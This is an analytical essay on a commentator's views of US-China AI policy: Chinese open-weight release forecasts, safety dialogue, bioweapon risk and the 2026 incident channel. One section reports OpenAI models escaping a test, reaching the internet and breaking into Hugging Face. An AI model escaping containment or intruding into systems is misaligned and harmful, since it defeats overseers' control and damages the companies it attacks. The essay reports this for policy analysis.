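In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed with technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Schneider expects restrictions once a Chinese model can hack as well as Mythos. Open weights bring China goodwill abroad and hurt American AI companies, but he thinks these benefits are diffuse, while the harm falls on a paranoid security state. He told Xu and Sheehan that everything would change once an official could write a memo saying separatists had used a Chinese model to steal Party documents. He also thinks Xi would rather keep a powerful cyberweapon than give it away, and that Chinese labs will need to charge for their best work.

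Xu answered that a closed model sold online could do about as much damage, and that governments should watch the few companies with enough chips to run such models. Sheehan was more worried about open weights, but he doubted that Beijing would give them up, because since 2023 China has presented itself as the country that shares AI while America withholds it. He expected officials to give a dangerous model first to ministries, then to state-owned companies and other large firms, and finally to allow its open release. He also thought the Reuters report might be about something else. As he remembered it, the officials came from the commerce ministry and the planning agency, which don't test models, and the commerce ministry may have wanted a veto over foreign deals, like the veto it gained over TikTok's algorithm.

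Schneider also expects a staged release, so he and Sheehan disagree mainly about how it ends. Sheehan thinks Beijing could fix its important systems and then go back to publishing weights, while Schneider thinks new dangers would keep appearing and a two-month delay could become six. Schneider's view seems to conflict with his remark to Mallaby that the worst of the hacking danger might pass in two or three years. The two are consistent if he expects Beijing to hold models back during those years, and his written forecast covers only the next two.

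That forecast appeared in ChinaTalk the day after Xi's speech. Schneider and three colleagues gave odds for what would happen to China's first Mythos-level model:

| | Released as usual | Staged release | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider thinks nationalisation is unlikely because Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce frontier breakthroughs by itself. Zhang recalled that China kept its nuclear weapons programme secret for years, and argued that a model is easier to hide than a factory. The four work together and follow the same news, yet their odds differ, which suggests that nobody should rely heavily on Schneider's 65%.

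Even if Schneider is right about the restrictions, they wouldn't show that Beijing believes in AGI. Sheehan told him that officials could fear a program that is very good at finding bugs without expecting AI to improve itself and escape human control. Schneider replied that Xi had already mentioned loss of control, so the idea was "bubbling up".

Sheehan's objection applies to Washington too. Mythos made the Trump administration afraid of hacking, but that doesn't prove its officials now expect AGI. Schneider's comparison may help predict when a government will start controlling AI, but it is much less useful for predicting when one will start racing to build AGI.

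### Evidence since July

Official policy has changed little. On 30 July the Politburo again told officials to carry out "AI+" and improve AI governance, according to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that in October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told foreign business leaders that AI was driving "industrial transformation". Chinese companies have also kept publishing strong models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its release counts against Schneider's forecast only if the model can hack as well as Mythos.

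The companies' interest in AGI has become clearer. Thompson wrote in September that experts had become less certain that China wasn't AGI-pilled, partly because of leaked remarks that Liang made to investors in May. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, noted that some Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about AI that improves itself. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that Chinese researchers expect AGI to arrive slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. If Qian is right, counting giant data centres, as the Skeptic did in 2025, could miss part of what China is doing.

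Some people building Chinese models do feel they are in a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) discusses a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He carries on because other companies would build it anyway, and because he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control AGI. Zhang found that Chinese technologists online overwhelmingly supported him. Political analysts in Beijing, by contrast, struggle to believe that Americans are sincere about AI and look for commercial motives or a plot against China. Her account fits Schneider's distinction between the companies and the state.

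The best evidence against his July position came in November, when the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The wording is ambiguous, as it was in 2023, because the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view. At most, it suggests that some people close to the leadership think superhuman AI is possible, but not that they expect it within years or want to spend heavily to build it first.

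## When he thinks an agreement with China could work

Schneider has become more hopeful about talking to Beijing. In July 2026 he told Matt Sheehan and Kevin Xu on ChinaTalk that two or three years earlier he had expected China to treat AI safety as a Western plot to slow it down. "That has definitely not happened," he said. He thinks Chinese officials decided for their own reasons that AI has dangers a government must deal with, so the two countries should have things to discuss, or at least to work on in parallel.

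This recollection is the only record of the prediction. His 2023 publications show him expecting rivalry, which isn't quite the same thing. The contents list of *AI’s Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) includes his reasons for thinking that "a US vs. China framing is all but inevitable". That summer, in ChinaTalk's *AI Competition*, he ran a piece by Bill Drexel, who warned AI safety advocates that praising China's AI rules looked to many in Washington like playing into the Party's hands. Schneider also had doubts about US regulation. According to Lawfare's notes on a 2023 episode, he "came in as a skeptic" when he interviewed two researchers who wanted rules for the most advanced models.

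His expectation was reasonable. Sheehan had shared it, because the first state newspaper he picked up in China, in 2008, called climate change a Western plot to hold the country down. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing, partly because of the export controls, gave the administration "a cold shoulder" when it first proposed talks on AI safety.

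Chinese officials seem to have been suspicious of the chip controls but not of AI safety. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for ChinaTalk, Huang described the plan that Xi announced in October 2023. The plan attacked "technological monopolies" but also called for testing AI according to its risks and keeping it under human control. A government can believe both that America is using chips to hold it back and that AI is dangerous.

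Some of the concern began in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety association, to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Matt Clifford, who prepared Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park for the prime minister, told Schneider in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that approaching Beijing had felt like "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave him a list of dangers much like the Western one, including AI that copies itself. Schneider wasn't surprised, because he thought people working on AI safety had all drawn on the same discussion.

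Officials can use the same words without feeling the same alarm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz asked a Chinese professor of AI safety whether colleagues at lunch compared their estimates of the chance of doom. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. People who helped draft a Chinese safety framework told Sheehan in September 2025 that the government had the subject on its agenda but hadn't decided what to think about it. There is good evidence that Beijing hasn't dismissed AI safety as a plot, but much less evidence of how worried it is.

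### Why he would wait

Mallaby told Schneider on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that he wanted a deal on China's open-weight models soon. Schneider thought asking for one now would be a mistake.

Schneider said two governments settle things much more easily when they agree on the problem. He contrasted this with the dispute over Iran, where one side wants a strait open and the other wants it closed. If Beijing doesn't believe that advanced AI is dangerous, it will see limits on AI as something America wants, and will expect something from America in return. Schneider imagined Washington "giving them chips to do something to save humanity". It is unclear from the automated transcript whether he meant semiconductors or bargaining chips.

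The one earlier attempt supports his view. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting achieved little, but people still discuss the idea of a "chips for safety" deal.

Schneider would see more to lose in such a deal than most people would, because he expects America's lead in computing power to last and would like America to keep it for the next 10 to 20 years. He also thinks the controls have worked. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he suggested that without them the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. If Washington traded chips for a promise that Beijing thought pointless, America would lose some of its lead and might get little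 safety in return, since Beijing would have no reason of its own to enforce the promise.

None of this is an argument against talks, which Schneider had already distinguished from agreeing on limits in his March 2024 conversation with Clifford. He said the Bletchley summit "felt like an easy case" because any government can agree that a new technology is important, but he was "very nervous" for the people who would have to follow it with actual limits.

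### The accident he expects

Schneider thinks an accident will probably persuade Beijing, and he cited a recent example. In the week he spoke to Mallaby, OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneider said Hugging Face at first suspected Chinese hackers and called the FBI, then learned two days later that the attack came from a test gone wrong. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate.

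The accident made Schneider less trusting of the leading companies. A week earlier, he said, he would have trusted them to move staff and computing power into safety whenever their models became too strong to control. Now he thought someone might have to make them do it. He had no good answer for who that would be, since the American government's testing centre had a budget of about $10 million a year. He expected a similar reaction in Beijing once Moonshot's Kimi, running in China, did what OpenAI's models had done.

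In May he had described another scenario to Sheehan and Gewirtz. A Chinese lab nine months behind would have a model comparable to Mythos in nine months. By then the rest of the world might have repaired its software, leaving China as the easiest target for criminals who wanted to hold a water-treatment plant to ransom. Chinese regulators would then have to test models for other risks as well as disloyalty to the Party.

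The wait could be short on either account. ChinaTalk's introduction to the July episode cites a co-founder of Zhipu, who expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS, which expected one in February 2027.

Schneider gave a roughly 30% chance to a future in which Chinese labs release very strong models and nothing like the Hugging Face break-in follows, because methods of controlling AI have improved. In that case, he said, "maybe we're in a world where it's okay". In the other 70%, such accidents happen and the Chinese state responds "in some sort of way". Beijing might then impose controls for its own sake, and America might not need a summit or any concessions. If the two sides did need to talk, the talks would be much easier.

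The 70% is therefore his estimate of the chance that China will have a serious accident and react to it, not the chance of an agreement. He introduced the figures with "whatever, give that a 30% chance", so they illustrate his reasoning and aren't a considered forecast.

The split leaves out the possibility that Beijing could cover up an accident, blame the Americans or hand the model to its own hackers. If it did one of those things a quarter of the time, the chance of a helpful reaction would drop from 70% to just over half. The 30% also looks too reassuring, because a model that never escapes from a test and always follows instructions can still help a criminal. Better control by the developer makes accidents rarer but doesn't necessarily prevent misuse, and misuse of open-weight models was Mallaby's main worry.

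### Climate, banks and hotlines

Schneider uses climate change as his model for how Beijing changes its mind. Over the 2010s, he said, the Chinese government "just convinced themselves that it was a problem". Sheehan added that Chinese scientists came to accept that climate change was real, the public was angry about air pollution, and the leadership saw that it could dominate green energy. He admitted that AI safety doesn't offer China industries to dominate. He still thought that Chinese leaders usually listened to science, though people could point to Covid as an exception.

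For what would happen afterwards, Schneider's comparison was a global financial crisis, in which governments cooperate because none of them wants another Great Depression.

Waiting looks risky in both comparisons. China took years to shift its position on climate, while the best AI models change every few months. In 2008, governments worked together closely only after large banks had begun to fail. Their cooperation limited the damage, but it came too late for people who had already lost their homes or jobs.

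Schneider told Sheehan and Xu that American officials have feared for 25 years a crisis in which they can't telephone Beijing to say "sorry, this was an accident". Successive presidents have failed to persuade China that military hotlines matter. AI safety hasn't gone the same way, which gives him hope. The comparison also supports his case for waiting, because 25 years of asking didn't create a shared fear of accidental war.

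Clifford, by contrast, thought China was willing to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 because it felt far behind, and that it might see no reason to take part if it felt ahead. Huawei's chips were already restoring China's confidence, and he doubted that a summit even six months later would have achieved as much. If he was right, each Chinese success makes a deal harder, which counts against Schneider's patience. Chinese models were much closer to the American ones in 2026, and Beijing still agreed to a dialogue. That supports Schneider on talks so far, but neither theory has been tested on limits.

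### Biological weapons

Mallaby's best objection was that there would be no defence if terrorists used an open-weight model to make a biological weapon. Defenders with enough computing power can find and repair flaws in software, but people in a shopping mall have no equivalent protection. He added that some people deny AI will ever help make such weapons, and asked whether Schneider agreed with them.

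"I don't have a good answer on this," Schneider said, and suggested Mallaby invite another guest. He found hacking easier to reason about because the danger was already obvious. He said he didn't know whether Beijing, which thinks it can cope with cyberattacks, would one day decide it couldn't cope with biological ones.

Mallaby exaggerated a little, since governments can stockpile vaccines and companies can screen orders for DNA. But these defences are slow and partial, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. The objection seriously weakens the argument for waiting, which depends on a first accident bad enough to frighten Beijing but mild enough to recover from. A leak of Party documents would fit that description, but an epidemic might not, and by then nobody could recall the model from the people who had downloaded it.

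Schneider's other defences don't help much here either. He hopes the cost of chips will leave serious hacking to governments, but someone who wants advice on growing a pathogen may need only one copy of a model. He partly conceded this, saying that even if only states could afford such models, everyone would be "crossing our fingers" that Xi, Putin and North Korea didn't want to kill a hundred million people.

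Schneider could reply, though he didn't, that Beijing has a stronger selfish reason to restrict models that help with biology than models that help with hacking. A disease released anywhere could reach China, and Beijing couldn't protect itself in advance the way it could by repairing its own systems before releasing a model that helps with hacking.

It is unclear whether Beijing sees this. In the May conversation, Sheehan suggested that China worried less than America about foreign terrorists with biological weapons, because it didn't feel besieged by them. "I think it's a bad take," Schneider answered. He asked whether Sheehan, looking at it from the Party's perspective, would really rule out Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, using a bioweapon. Gewirtz agreed with Schneider that the Party always plans for the worst. He thought it had assumed that AI added little to the danger,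 but that this might be changing. Schneider also pointed out that people in China can't freely discuss terrorism or organised crime in public, so a lack of public concern proves little.

Chinese experts have shown signs of concern in private. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with them, told Brookings in July that anxiety about AI and national security seemed to unite the two countries. The discussion covered cyber and biological risks. If Chinese officials share those experts' concern, Washington could raise biological risks now without offering concessions to get Beijing interested.

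### What the two sides could discuss now

When Schneider asked what the United States and China could agree on, Sheehan proposed keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. He would leave out what the two governments do to each other. Sheehan thought each should assume that the other's spies will use the best AI they can get to hack it, and that talks wouldn't change this.

Open weights make even this harder. A company that sells access to its model can watch for suspicious customers, but it can't watch people who have downloaded the model. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep publishing weights, and the big American ones mostly don't. Sheehan had heard proposals to build safeguards into the weights, but he didn't know how well that could work.

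He was more confident about testing. He said in May that Chinese companies spent so much effort on their government's compliance tests that they did little voluntary testing for extreme risks, while American companies, which had few legal duties, did much more. The United States could show Chinese regulators and companies how to look for dangerous abilities. But a good test for an ability can also help a developer build it, so Sheehan would share only fairly general methods. He described all this as having "a low ceiling, but a lot to do within it".

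Xu suggested talks on the social effects of AI, such as layoffs and rules for driverless taxis. Schneider first said this didn't matter much and would produce "good meetings, some mileage", but he soon corrected himself and called such discussions "net positive" for both countries and the world. He had noticed that China and America were both writing rules to protect children from AI. Sheehan said that China's regulation of AI companions, which took effect the day they spoke, had borrowed from bills in California and New York. He doubted that official talks on layoffs would teach either side much, because the two countries treat workers so differently.

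### Between a treaty and no deal

Mallaby argued that governments should slow AI down everywhere or nowhere. If Washington delays American models while Chinese ones keep coming, the threat grows without any improvement in defences. David Sacks starts from the same reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion, that America shouldn't slow itself because it can't slow China. Schneider accepted neither argument. He thought holding back a strong model while defenders used it to repair software was worthwhile even without Chinese cooperation, and that Washington had other ways to slow Chinese developers.

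He is also less hostile to agreements than some opponents of AI treaties. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, recommends talks and voluntary norms but warns against binding commitments "at all costs". It argues that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was valuable because it kept the two sides talking, not because of arms control. Schneider would accept a settlement once both governments feared the same thing, and he objects only to the timing of an agreement and what would be conceded to get it.

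For now, Schneider's position is close to that of *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), which recommends a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. This would avoid the trade Schneider dislikes, but it would also exclude the open-weight models that Mallaby most wanted to discuss. Schneider can accept that because he expects Beijing to restrict its strongest models on its own. Someone who doubts that forecast has more reason to want open weights on the agenda.

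### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the Geneva talks. Sheehan, speaking to Schneider just before the summit, thought the Americans were the ones pushing the subject. He had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain or of a hotline that either side would use as soon as something went wrong.

A hotline of sorts followed in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super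 intelligence" for all AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements. The Chinese statement uses "AI", but the passages on AI are otherwise nearly identical, and neither limits what companies may build or publish.

Going by Schneider's argument, one would have expected less than this before an accident in China, though an exchange of views commits Beijing to very little. The summit also complicates his contrast with the military. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, the subject on which he had described decades of frustration.

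The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American company, officials in Washington would probably suspect a deliberate attack, as Hugging Face did in July. Someone in Beijing would have to call quickly to explain that it was an accident. American presidents have long wanted the military hotlines to be used this way.
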